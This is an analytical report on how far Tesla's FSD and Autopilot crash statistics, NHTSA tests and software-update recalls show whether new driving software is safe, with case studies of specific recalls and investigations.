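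A new version's overall crash rate can also fall even if some dangers get worse, for example if it stops more reliably at red lights but less reliably at railway crossings. In August 2026 Lambert reported a driver's account that a car running v14.3.7, then the latest version, failed to stop at an active crossing and nearly hit a train. Tesla's labellers had already worked on railway crossings after earlier news reports of the same problem. The incident is evidence that v14.3.7 could make this mistake, but one near miss cannot show whether it did so more or less often than v14.3.6.

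### What else changes besides the software

Even with enough crashes, Tesla would have to rule out other reasons for a change in the rate. The best public data for this come from Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, which the company gave to European regulators and later published. Its North American crash data cover January to October of 2024 and 2025, for cars with the fourth-generation computer. Tesla says it spent several months auditing the data with the Dutch vehicle authority. The 2025 data contain 382 "major" collisions, those in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, in 1.9 billion miles on FSD.

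Collision rates depend heavily on road type. On FSD, major collisions were five times as frequent per mile on residential streets as on highways. Between 2024 and 2025, the highway share of FSD driving fell from 68 to 63 percent as people used it more in towns, yet the overall rate of major collisions fell by 20 percent. If drivers had kept to the 2024 mix of roads, it would have fallen by 26 percent, so the raw figure understates the improvement. A shift back toward highways would lower the overall rate even if a new version were no safer.

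The data show a clear improvement only on busy local streets, where the rate fell by 43 percent, far more than chance would readily explain. The rate on highways rose by 17 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 22 percent fall to a 75 percent rise. Ten months of driving in each year was not enough for Tesla to tell whether FSD had become safer or more dangerous on highways, and each of those periods covers several versions.

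Shorter periods are noisier still. On residential streets, FSD had 16 major collisions in 30 million miles in the third quarter of 2025, then 15 in 13 million miles in October, so the rate more than doubled. On arterial roads, the rate fell by about three quarters between the same two periods, but the October rate is based on a single crash. Depending on the road type, someone could use these figures to argue that an October update made FSD safer or more dangerous.

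The group of people using FSD also changes. FSD mileage on these cars grew about 4.5 times in a year, so many of the people using it in 2025 were new to it. Enthusiasts who install updates immediately may be more attentive than owners who install them later, or more willing to take risks. If Tesla sends a version to a few thousand cars first and tracks their crash rate, that rate will depend on those owners as well as on the software.

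Hardware causes a similar problem, because the newest versions often go first to the newest cars. The dashboard covers about 700 million of the more than 1.3 billion miles that customers drove on FSD in the third quarter of 2025, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Safety Report* (2025). Most of the rest presumably came from cars with older computers, which may have a different crash rate.

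Tesla could remove many of these differences by choosing at random which eligible cars get an update first. The two groups would then have, on average, the same mix of drivers, roads, weather and hardware. Drug trials use the same method, and Tesla could do it cheaply because it updates cars wirelessly. It would still need 1.8 billion miles on each version to detect a 20 percent difference in airbag crashes, so it would have to release updates less often or settle for detecting only large changes. In the dashboard's fleet-wide studies, Tesla groups crashes by year and quarter, not by software version.

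### Is FSD seven times safer than a human driver?

Tesla publishes a much simpler claim. In July 2025 its finance chief said a car on FSD was ten times safer, and from November the company's figure was seven times. By November 2026 it was nine times, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), published in a newsletter critical of the company. Figures released in February 2026 show 830 major collisions in 4.4 billion miles, or one per 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Tesla compares this with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver.

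Tesla uses different criteria for the two numbers. It counts an FSD crash as major only if a restraint deploys. For the national figure, it uses a federal sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing, and counts every vehicle involved. The national total therefore includes a car that drove away with a dented bumper if the other car was towed.

On its methodology page, Tesla argues that the tow-away sample is the closest match because the broader federal crash sample contains too many minor collisions, about 72 percent of them with property damage only, and the fatal-crash database is too narrow. Reuters found that the tow-away sample also records airbag deployments, so a closer match was available. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the older calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes on both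 sides, and Tesla's advantage fell from tenfold to about threefold.

The cars also differ. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, and newer cars of all makes have more equipment for avoiding crashes. This equipment could matter a lot. In Tesla's own data for 2025, manually driven Teslas without active safety features such as automatic emergency braking had 1.18 major collisions per million miles, compared with 0.51 for those that had such features. Drivers and roads explain part of the gap, but newer Teslas do far better than older ones even with FSD off.

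Critics also object to how Tesla counts crashes in which the driver takes over just before impact. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on during the last five seconds, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If a car using FSD drifts toward a barrier and the driver takes over seven seconds before hitting it, Tesla does not count the crash against FSD. But a 30-second window would add crashes that had nothing to do with the software. Tesla could settle the matter by publishing the crash rate for both windows.

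In a letter to NHTSA on 16 June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal repeated these three criticisms, relying mostly on Reuters (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They added that a crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it, so Tesla may miss some of the worst crashes. They asked whether NHTSA had ever checked Tesla's claims, and urged it to require mileage, road types and the method behind any public safety claim. NHTSA did not address the findings when Reuters asked about them.

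Most of these objections concern the comparison with the average American driver. Tesla says its best evidence is the comparison between Teslas on FSD and Teslas that people drive themselves with active safety features on. This comparison is much better because both groups have similar cars and the same crash sensors, and a lost data connection could hide crashes in either. In the 2025 data, the manual crash rate is about 2.5 times the FSD rate, partly because a larger share of FSD miles are on highways. If manual drivers had used FSD's mix of roads, their rate would have been about twice FSD's.

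Doubling safety would still be a large benefit, but Tesla's data cannot show that the software caused it. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and calls its results "observational associations". Drivers choose when to use FSD, and if they turn it off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, the hardest miles count as manual driving. The FSD figure also covers the software and a supervising human together, so it does not show how safely the software would drive alone.

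Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that "we can conclude nothing useful" from the November 2025 report. He was right about the report's headline claims. The later dashboard deserves more credit because it includes the counts, miles and road types that outsiders need to check the arithmetic.

Newer crash counts look worse. Motorhead counted 536 highway crashes with airbag deployments in Tesla's reports to NHTSA for January to September 2026, up 160 percent from a year earlier, and 414 on other roads, up 186 percent. FSD's daily mileage roughly doubled between the third quarter of 2025 and April 2026, so crashes may well have grown faster than driving. More city driving cannot explain the rise on highways. But the crash reports also include Autopilot, and the mileage figures cover different months, so Motorhead's conclusion that FSD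 has become less safe than human drivers is much stronger than the data support. NHTSA could find out whether FSD has become less safe by asking Tesla for monthly crashes and miles on each version.

### NHTSA's "40 percent" claim

NHTSA once made its own before-and-after comparison of a Tesla update and got it badly wrong. In January 2017 it closed an investigation of Autopilot, opened after a fatal crash in Florida, without finding a defect. In its closing report, NHTSA said that Tesla's crash rate had fallen by almost 40 percent after the company installed Autosteer, from 1.3 airbag deployments per million miles to 0.8. Tesla repeated the figure in its defence.

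Quality Control Systems, a small statistics consultancy, sued for the data and published a reanalysis in 2019, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*. Only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars in the data had complete mileage from before and after the update. The crash rate in those cars rose by 59 percent after the update.

Much of the mileage for the other cars was missing, and NHTSA had left the gaps out of its calculation. The missing miles were concentrated in cars with little recorded driving before Autosteer, which made the earlier crash rate look too high. For example, suppose a group of cars drives two million miles before an update and has two crashes, a rate of one per million miles. If the records include both crashes but only one million of the miles, the rate appears to be two per million. The update will then seem to halve the crash rate even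 if it changes nothing.

The 59 percent increase is not a reliable estimate of Autosteer's effect either, because the cars with complete records were a small and unusual group. NHTSA had also compared crashes before and after Autosteer was installed, whether or not drivers were using it. The agency said in 2018 that it had not assessed the system's effectiveness. By then the 40 percent figure had circulated for more than a year, and outsiders could not check it until NHTSA released the data.

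### What independent researchers have found

In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published studies of partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars. They compared crashes and insurance claims for cars with partial automation against those for similar cars with only conventional crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. The researchers found little evidence that partial automation prevented additional crashes. Neither system is as capable as FSD, and insurance records do not show whether a driver had the system on, so the comparison could miss a real effect.

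Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, had earlier adjusted Tesla's published Autopilot figures for road type and drivers' ages, and found that much of the apparent advantage came from where people used the system and who they were. Goodall had to take the adjustments from other datasets because Tesla had not published its own. In January 2023 Tesla also recalculated several years of its crash rates. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) examines that revision. When a company revises its figures without releasing the underlying crash records, outsiders have trouble telling whether the rates changed because of safety or because of how crashes were counted.

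Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, does this better. According to Reuters, it compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities, adjusts for the roads they use, matches crashes by severity, and works with outside researchers on peer-reviewed papers. Waymo's task is easier because no driver decides when to switch the system off, but Tesla could still match crashes by severity and let outsiders check its data.

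### What a passed test says about the next version

Regulators can test a car without waiting for crashes. Recent Tesla Model Ys, for example, passed an NHTSA benchmark. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle* lists four new pass/fail tests: automatic braking for pedestrians, lane-keeping assistance, blind-spot warning and blind-spot intervention. The car also passed the four older tests, which cover forward-collision warning, lane-departure warning and two kinds of emergency braking.

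These features work in the background while a person drives, and they can save lives. But none of the eight tests checks whether FSD stops at red lights, yields when turning left or copes with glare. Electrek's *Tesla Model Y first to pass NHTSA’s new ADAS tests* credited Tesla for the result but noted that the tests cover the basics. Shepardson reported for Reuters that when NHTSA announced the pass, it was still investigating whether FSD could detect poor visibility and warn drivers about it.

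NHTSA also defines the result by build date. It applies to 2026 Model Ys made on or after 12 November 2025, and the announcement does not name a software version. A build date is less useful for emergency braking that depends on software than for a bumper, because an update can change the braking after the car is built. In 2018 Consumer Reports measured a Model 3's stopping distance from 60 miles per hour at 152 feet, then at 133 feet after Tesla sent out a braking update. That update made the car safer, but a later one could make another car less safe, and owners would still see the old test result.

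Repeating a test on every version would solve that problem, and computers can run many driving scenarios overnight. But it is hard to cover enough of what happens on the road. Tesla reports more than 230,000 scenario tests of FSD on fixed routes in six European cities, including junctions, crossings and roundabouts, with no "safety-critical" events. By the 3/r rule, this result is consistent with a dangerous failure rate as high as one in 77,000 such scenarios. If FSD met just one comparable scenario per mile, customers driving 29 million miles a day could face up to 380 dangerous failures daily. Drivers would catch most of them. But even if FSD failed only a tenth as often as that, a new version that doubled the failure rate would still be more likely than not to pass the same tests.

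Fixed tests also lose value once a developer can train for them. Former employees told Reuters that before Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin, staff filmed the service area extensively and trained the software on particular manoeuvres on particular streets. This is sensible preparation for a taxi service, but it makes good performance on those streets poor evidence of how the software drives elsewhere. To learn much about a new version, a regulator would have to test that version, including on roads that Tesla did not know about in advance.

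## When does a software update count as a recall?

Tesla sends its cars new driving software every week or two, and most of these updates don't appear in the recall records. A few do, because the duty to recall depends on whether the cars have a safety defect, not on how easy the defect is to fix.

NHTSA applied this rule to Tesla in a letter of 12 October 2021. NHTSA (2021) wrote that a manufacturer whose wireless update reduces the danger from a safety defect must also file a recall notice on time. It added that the five working days for filing start when the manufacturer "knew or should have known" of the defect. On that reading, a company cannot delay the deadline by not calling a problem a defect.

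The rule is hard to apply to software because an update that reduces a risk is not necessarily a repair. If a carmaker starts selling brighter headlights, the old ones may still have been good enough. Deciding whether an update needs a recall requires judging the version it replaces, and the manufacturer is usually the first to make that judgment.

Repairing a faulty part tends to reveal the problem, because a company cannot replace brake hoses in 300,000 cars, for example, without involving dealers and owners. With an over-the-air update, it can change how the whole fleet behaves before anyone outside the company has called the old behaviour a defect, and describe the change in the release notes as an improvement. By the time NHTSA asks about it, few cars may still have the old software.

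### An update in the middle of an investigation

In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation into Autopilot after several cars using it crashed into emergency vehicles stopped on highways with their lights flashing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices for* (2021). In late September, Tesla sent some of its cars an update that, with Autopilot on, looked for flashing emergency lights in the dark, alerted the driver and changed the car's speed. Tesla did not file a recall, and about two weeks later NHTSA sent its letter asking why.

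NHTSA asked for the history of the update, including any release in "shadow mode", in which new software runs in the background without controlling the car. It also asked for a list of the incidents that led Tesla to develop the update. For each crash in the investigation, Tesla had to assess whether the update would have changed the timing or the outcome. Tesla also had to tell the agency by 1 November whether it would file a recall and, if not, give its technical or legal reasons.

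Whether the update would have prevented past crashes was a difficult question for Tesla. A "yes" would have let NHTSA argue that the old software was defective, while a "no" would have meant that the new feature was less useful than it seemed. If Tesla said yes, it could still have argued that Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so spotting a parked fire engine is the driver's job, and the update gave inattentive drivers extra help that the car had never needed to provide. NHTSA would have answered that manufacturers are responsible for the inattention they can foresee.

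When Tesla filed its next software recall a few weeks later, InsideEVs noted that the company had still not filed one for the emergency-light update. The investigation eventually led to a recall of about two million cars, but that recall concerned how Autopilot keeps drivers attentive.

### Three recalls of FSD Beta

The recall that InsideEVs was reporting on, 21V-846, began with a faulty update that Tesla sent to customers testing FSD Beta late on Saturday 23 October 2021. In some cars, two computer chips stopped communicating properly when one of them woke from a low-power mode. The neural networks on that chip then ran unevenly and produced wrong speed estimates for other vehicles, so the car could sound a false collision warning or brake hard for no reason.

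Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) describes what happened next. Customers began to complain on Sunday morning. Within hours Tesla had cancelled the release for cars that had not yet installed it. On the others it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, went back to an older version, or did both. By Sunday evening its engineers could reproduce the fault and had written a correction, which they tested overnight and began sending out on Monday morning. Tesla decided on Tuesday that this was a recall and filed the report on Friday. By then all but 17 of the 11,704 cars had the corrected software. (Justia's *Tesla Model Y 2021*, a copy of NHTSA's summary, gives 11,728 cars.) Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

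This case was easy to classify because the software did something Tesla had never intended, and sudden braking in traffic is plainly dangerous. Tesla decided on a recall only after it had started sending the repair to cars. NHTSA's letter, sent two weeks before that decision, may have influenced the company, though Tesla did not mention it in the chronology.

The next recall, 22V-037, was for software that worked as Tesla had designed it. A function called "rolling stop" let a car pass through an all-way stop, a junction with a stop sign on every approach, at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the car did this only if the owner had enabled the function in the settings, the car was travelling below that speed, visibility was sufficient, the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and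 every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. Otherwise, the car stopped fully.

Tesla had introduced the function in October 2020, and by January 2022 it was on 53,822 cars. The company met NHTSA to discuss it on 10 and 19 January, decided on a recall on 20 January, and sent out an update that disabled the function in February. Tesla knew of no related crashes, injuries or complaints.

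Tesla had limited the function to rolling through stop signs in situations that looked safe, as many human drivers do. The car relied on its own cameras and neural networks to identify those situations. If they failed to detect a cyclist, the car would roll through when it should have stopped, and the driver would have less time to notice the mistake. States set most traffic law, and behaviour that breaks it is not automatically a federal safety defect. The behaviour becomes a defect if it creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, even if the manufacturer intended it.

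The largest of the three recalls, 23V-085, covered all 362,758 cars that had FSD Beta or were about to get it. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) lists four situations in which the system might break traffic laws or customs before some drivers stepped in:

- driving through certain intersections on a "stale" yellow light, one that has been yellow for some time
- stopping too briefly at certain stop signs, particularly when no one else was there
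- adjusting its speed poorly where the speed limit changes
- going straight on from certain turn-only lanes

In this case NHTSA acted first, raising its concerns on 25 January 2023 and asking Tesla to file a recall. After several meetings, Tesla agreed on 7 February to what it called a voluntary recall, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". Tesla had found 18 warranty claims that might be related, but knew of no injuries or deaths. The earliest claim dated from May 2019, well over a year before the first customers received FSD Beta, so at least some of the 18 probably had another cause.

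Tesla had disputed NHTSA's analysis in another document, but in its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, it wrote that it "has decided that a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety exists" in their cars. A company can disagree with NHTSA and still file a recall, but once it files, it has to treat the problem as a safety defect.

The three reports also differ in how precisely Tesla described the problem and the fix. For the false braking, Tesla identified the technical cause and the software version that corrected it. For the rolling stops, it listed every condition required for the function to operate and promised to keep the function disabled in all later releases. For the traffic-law recall, it left the cause blank and promised an update that would "improve how FSD Beta negotiates certain driving maneuvers". It did not explain how much the system would improve or how anyone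 could check.

### Fixes without a recall

Tesla has repaired some problems without a recall even though NHTSA was investigating them. The best documented repairs were to Actually Smart Summon, which lets owners use a phone app to call a parked car to them. The car drives itself slowly across a car park or private land while the owner watches and can stop it. On 6 January 2025, after reports of crashes, NHTSA opened an investigation (PE24033) covering about 2.6 million cars.

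NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation closed the case on 3 April 2026. Its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2026), counts 159 incidents, including 97 crashes. Most often the car hit a parking gate, a neighbouring car or a short bollard, typically early in the session. The app did not always show owners everything around the car, so they could not tell that it was about to hit something. In two crashes, snow covered the front cameras and the car kept going and hit parked vehicles. The owners could see on their phones that a camera was blocked, but did not stop the car.

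Tesla sent out six updates during the investigation:

| Date | Updates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | 2 | Detect blocked cameras |
| 20 and 30 January 2025 | 2 | Miss fewer blockages from snow or condensation |
| 6 February 2025 | 1 | React better to moving gates |
| 20 November 2025 | 1 | Detect objects with an additional neural network |

NHTSA closed the case because incidents were rare and minor. Only a "fraction of 1%" of millions of sessions led to an incident. If "millions" means at least two million, there was fewer than one reported incident per 12,500 sessions, though owners may not have reported every scratch. Nobody was hurt, no airbag deployed, and no car needed towing.

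NHTSA closed its Tesla Smart Summon investigation citing the low number and low severity of incidents, and listed Tesla's six software updates as the outcome of the case. Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* reported that the agency had found the updates adequate, but NHTSA's summary does not compare incident rates before and after them. The agency also wrote that closing the case "does not constitute a finding that a safety-related defect does not exist" and reserved the right to act later. Tesla therefore changed the feature six times without either side formally deciding whether the original version had been defective.

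The legal test for a recall concerns how much danger people face, so the harm a future crash might do matters more than the number of past crashes. It therefore makes sense that rolling stops led to a recall with no crashes, while a feature with 97 crashes did not. A car that creeps into a bollard will usually dent a bumper, but one that enters a junction without stopping can kill a cyclist.

Electrek also noted that Tesla had reported no Smart Summon crashes under the crash-reporting order when the investigation began. This was unsurprising, because the order covers only public roads and, for Level 2 systems, only fairly serious crashes. Tesla provided 142 of the incident reports, and NHTSA received 17 directly. Without an investigation, the public would probably have learned of only a small part of the problem.

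A repair in Joppa, Maryland, is harder to defend. While looking into reports that cars using FSD were running red lights, NHTSA, the Maryland Transportation Authority and the state police found that several incidents had happened at the same intersection in Joppa, which suggested that the fault was repeatable. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened a formal investigation that October, says the agency "understands that Tesla has since taken action to address the issue at this intersection".

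NHTSA did not explain what Tesla had done or when. Tesla might have corrected a map, added a special instruction for the junction in Joppa, or retrained the network on recordings from it. These fixes would have different effects at other junctions. Correcting the map might be a complete repair if the map was wrong only in Joppa. But if the network was misreading a common arrangement of traffic lights, a special instruction would protect drivers at one junction and leave the danger at every similar one.

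NHTSA had identified six crashes nationwide in which a car on FSD entered an intersection against a red light, and people were hurt in four of them, so low severity cannot explain the lack of a recall here. The agency had not asked for a recall because it had not yet decided whether FSD had a defect. But the rule in its 2021 letter applies to manufacturers before that decision. If Tesla knew, or should have known, that the fault in Joppa was a safety defect, it owed NHTSA a recall notice when it repaired the fault. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that NHTSA and Tesla were still meeting about the traffic violations the following spring.

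### Is "recall" the wrong word?

Musk has objected for years to calling software updates recalls. In September 2022, after a recall of 1.1 million Teslas, he called the term "outdated & inaccurate". When Tesla recalled FSD Beta the following February, Fortune (2023) reported, he wrote that using the word for an over-the-air update was "anachronistic and just flat wrong". He was agreeing with a Twitter user who wanted separate terms for recalls and software updates. Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla, identified the user as an analyst at the investment firm ARK Invest and reported that Tesla fixes more than half of its recalls by download. Other carmakers do this too, including Ford, which used an over-the-air update to fix nearly 49,000 electric Mustangs.

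Musk has a point about what owners are likely to think, since to most people a recall means taking the car to a garage. Much of recall law exists to find owners and persuade them to do so. Under the U.S. Code, a manufacturer may have to take extra steps to trace them and stress how serious the risk is. An over-the-air update usually makes this unnecessary. Tesla planned to send its letters about the false-braking recall on 28 December 2021, nine weeks after it had sent the correction. For nearly every owner, the letter described a fault that had lasted less than two days and no longer required them to do anything. People who get several letters like that may throw away one about a defect that needs a repair, such as a faulty seat belt.

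The case for treating these updates as recalls is that a recall carries obligations that an ordinary update does not. Fortune (2023) argued that Tesla could not patch FSD Beta on its own, because it had to follow federal procedures, stop selling affected cars in the meantime, and fix the problem to the regulator's satisfaction.

The ban on selling affected cars made little difference in these cases. In all three reports, Tesla stated that it did not install the faulty software on new cars at the factory. The requirement to provide a free remedy also changed little, since Tesla does not normally charge for bug fixes. NHTSA does not have to approve a remedy before the manufacturer sends it out. The agency can challenge an inadequate one later, which is a weaker check than Fortune suggested.

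The public record is much more valuable. The dates show when people outside Tesla could read an official account of each fix:

| Problem | When the fix went out | First official account of the fix | Planned letters to owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency lights | Late September 2021 | NHTSA's letter, 12 October 2021 | No recall |
| False braking | 25 October 2021 | Recall report, 29 October 2021 | 28 December 2021 |
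| Rolling stops | February 2022 | Recall report, 27 January 2022 | 28 March 2022 |
| FSD Beta and traffic laws | From 6 March 2023 | Recall report, 15 February 2023 | 15 April 2023 |
| Smart Summon | January to November 2025 | NHTSA's closing summary, 3 April 2026 | No recall |
| Red lights in Joppa | By October 2025 | One sentence from NHTSA, 7 October 2025 | No recall |

In two of the recalls, Tesla filed its report before the repair was ready, which gave drivers time to protect themselves. From mid-February 2023, anyone who read about the FSD Beta recall knew to be careful at yellow lights and in turn-only lanes until the new version arrived. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Improve Certain FSD Beta Driving Operations* lists version 11.3.1 as the remedy, but cars with an older Nvidia processor could not get it at first, so some drivers had to wait longer. In all three recalls, the letters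 to owners came too late to help most people, who had to rely on the public filing and the resulting news coverage for a warning. Fortune (2023) covered the FSD Beta recall on the day NHTSA announced it.

A recall also commits the manufacturer to a remedy, but the usefulness of that commitment depends on its wording. Anyone with an affected car could check whether Tesla had disabled rolling stops by driving up to an empty four-way junction. The promise to "improve" FSD Beta in four situations is almost impossible to test, because a version that ran stale yellow lights one percent less often would technically satisfy it.

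That vagueness later became a practical problem. When NHTSA opened its traffic-violation investigation in October 2025, the incidents it listed included cars on FSD going straight from turn-only lanes, one of the four behaviours in the 2023 recall. These reports do not prove that the 2023 remedy failed, because Tesla had by then rebuilt the software around an end-to-end network. But if the recall report had included a measurable target, NHTSA could have checked each later version against it.

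Tesla's promise to keep rolling stops disabled in all later versions is a better model for software that keeps changing. But the promise was easy to make in 2022, because Tesla could switch the function off. An end-to-end network has no such switch, so Tesla would have to test each new version to know whether it was keeping the promise.

Manufacturers must also report how many recalled cars they have fixed. When cars are repaired in a garage, NHTSA can tell from this figure how many dangerous cars are still on the road. An over-the-air remedy soon reaches nearly every car, as the false-braking update did within days, but the figure then measures only how many cars installed the update, not whether the new software fixed the defect.

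These cases are a much stronger argument for changing how companies notify owners than for exempting updates from recalls. A manufacturer can meet its main recall duties without the car going anywhere. Congress could remove most of the confusion Musk complained about by calling an over-the-air recall a "safety update" and keeping every duty the same. If Congress also removed the duty to file, the public would learn about most safety repairs the way it learned about Joppa, if it learned about them at all.

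### Proposals since 2025

NHTSA still uses the term "recall" and still imposes the duties that come with it. In November 2025, it asked the White House budget office to renew approval for the paperwork that recalls require, including notices to the agency, owners and dealers (NHTSA, 2025). The agency had invited comments on these requirements in October 2023, eight months after Musk called the term "flat wrong", and received none.

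NHTSA now separates over-the-air recalls from others in its statistics. Its *2025 annual recalls report* (2026) charts the recalls each carmaker fixed by over-the-air update from 2021 to 2025. This gives readers part of the distinction Musk wanted without weakening anyone's obligations.

At a summit on the future of recalls in early November 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said that the agency regulates over-the-air recalls the same way as garage recalls, but is exploring more flexible ways to notify owners. *美国NHTSA推进车辆召回机制改革，将OTA升级作为提升修复率核心路径* (2026), from the Chinese car-news agency 网通社, reported that about 40 percent of owners who skip a recall repair cite inconvenience as a main reason, and that over-the-air remedies usually reach a high share of cars. It also described a 2024 case in which Tesla fixed a fault in the tyre-pressure warnings of about 700,000 cars before the formal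 recall notices went out. NHTSA was taking public comments until 5 December.

Most of the agency's other plans are for repairs that still have to be done in a garage. It is offering states $1.5 million to add recall information to vehicle registration renewals, because notices from state motor-vehicle departments sometimes produce two or three times as many repairs as a manufacturer's notices alone. In *NHTSA funding could help truck owners catch safety recalls sooner*, Garner-Bunch (2026) pointed out that earlier warnings would also help small trucking firms schedule repairs and avoid unexpected downtime.

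Congress is also considering a change to recall notices. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), the text of a proposed Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, would let owners choose to receive the notices only electronically and reverse that choice later. A manufacturer could drop the paper letter only if the owner asked. ASA's *U.S. House Energy and Commerce Committee Passes Motor Vehicle Modernization Act* (2026) describes the change more broadly, as permission to send notices by email and other digital means. The committee took up the bill on 21 May 2026 and approved it 48 to 1 for inclusion in a larger transport bill, according to Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions*.

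Electronic notices would suit over-the-air recalls. Tesla could have told owners about the false braking the same day it sent the correction, instead of nine weeks later. Electronic notices would make no difference to a repair like the one in Joppa, because a manufacturer that has not declared a defect does not have to send any notice.

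## Did the largest Autopilot recall fix the problem?

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars to make drivers pay more attention while using Autopilot. Recall 23V-838 covered nearly every Tesla in the United States with Autosteer. Unlike the recalls for false braking and rolling stops, it mainly addressed the driver's behavior. NHTSA had concluded that Tesla's cars did too little to keep drivers watching the road.

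### Recommendations from 2017

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, had asked for similar changes six years earlier. It had investigated a 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. In September 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to suitable conditions and find better ways to sense whether the driver was paying attention.

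At the time, Autopilot checked whether drivers were paying attention mainly by detecting a slight force on the steering wheel. A driver can supply that force by resting a hand on the wheel while reading a phone. Better driver monitoring would help on any road, while limiting where Autopilot works would keep it away from crossing traffic whether or not the driver was watching.

Tesla was the only one of the six carmakers that did not reply to the NTSB. The board repeated its advice in 2020 after investigating two more deaths. In Mountain View, California, a driver who had been playing a game on a phone hit a highway barrier. In Delray Beach, Florida, a Tesla again drove into the side of a crossing truck. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to examine whether foreseeable misuse of Autopilot and its availability on unsuitable roads created an unreasonable risk. In October 2021 the board's chair, Jennifer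 Homendy, wrote to Musk that Tesla still had not formally responded.

### How NHTSA sorted 956 crashes

By then NHTSA was investigating the Autopilot crashes into stopped emergency vehicles. It had opened a preliminary evaluation, PE21-020, on 13 August 2021, covering eleven incidents. On 8 June 2022 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, and widened it to other kinds of crash.

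When NHTSA closed the case, it described its method in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. For 446 crashes between early 2018 and August 2022, they examined video from the cars, event data recorders and computer logs. The other 510 came from the crash-reporting order and ran through August 2023. For these, investigators relied mainly on Tesla's written narratives and had video and logs for only some of the crashes.

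| What investigators found | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver seemed to cancel Autosteer by accident, leaving cruise control on | 111 | 0 |
| FSD Beta crash | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Excluded: another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Excluded: Autopilot not fully engaged, or unrelated | 81 | 7 |
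| Excluded: evidence inconclusive | 131 | 4 |

NHTSA excluded 377 of the crashes, more than a third, so it did not blame Autopilot for every crash in which someone had used it. The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA also lists 49 injuries, but its table counts injuries only in the first group of crashes, so the true number is probably higher.

Investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. In 59 of them, an attentive driver would have seen it at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those, more than ten seconds before. A car travelling at 70 miles per hour covers more than 500 feet in five seconds. In 82 percent of the 135 crashes where investigators reconstructed the driver's reaction, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

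These drivers had met Tesla's criteria for being engaged, yet they did nothing about an obstacle in plain view. That is strong evidence that Autopilot's checks were not measuring engagement.

The crash files are weaker evidence about Autopilot drivers in general. Attentive drivers brake in time, so they rarely appear in them. NHTSA could not tell from the files what share of drivers were inattentive, or how many crashes Autopilot had prevented. It did not need to know either to find a defect, because the legal test covers misuse that a manufacturer could foresee. But the agency therefore had no measure of drivers' attention before the recall to compare with their attention afterwards.

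NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier" because it combined weak checks on the driver with few limits on use. A difference in how the systems handled steering may explain many of the accidental cancellations. Autopilot resisted slight turns of the wheel, and a firmer turn switched Autosteer off, while the other systems that NHTSA tested paused their steering and then resumed it. A Tesla driver could nudge the wheel, switch off Autosteer without realising, and continue at the same speed because cruise control was still on. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA examined in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the override.

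The agency concluded that foreseeable misuse had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. In one of the fatal crashes it reviewed, a Model Y on Autopilot hit a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023. A Tesla on Autopilot had also hit a crossing truck in Williston seven years earlier. The NTSB's first recommendation would have made Autopilot unavailable on roads like the one in Warrenton.

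### What Tesla agreed to change

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in a series of meetings between 16 October and 4 December 2023, and Tesla decided on a recall on 5 December. In the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), filed with NHTSA, Tesla wrote that it was acting "in the interest of resolving" the investigation and did not concur with the agency's analysis. It had found nine warranty claims that might be related. Warranty claims are a poor guide to this kind of defect, since a driver who was looking at a phone has no broken part to report.

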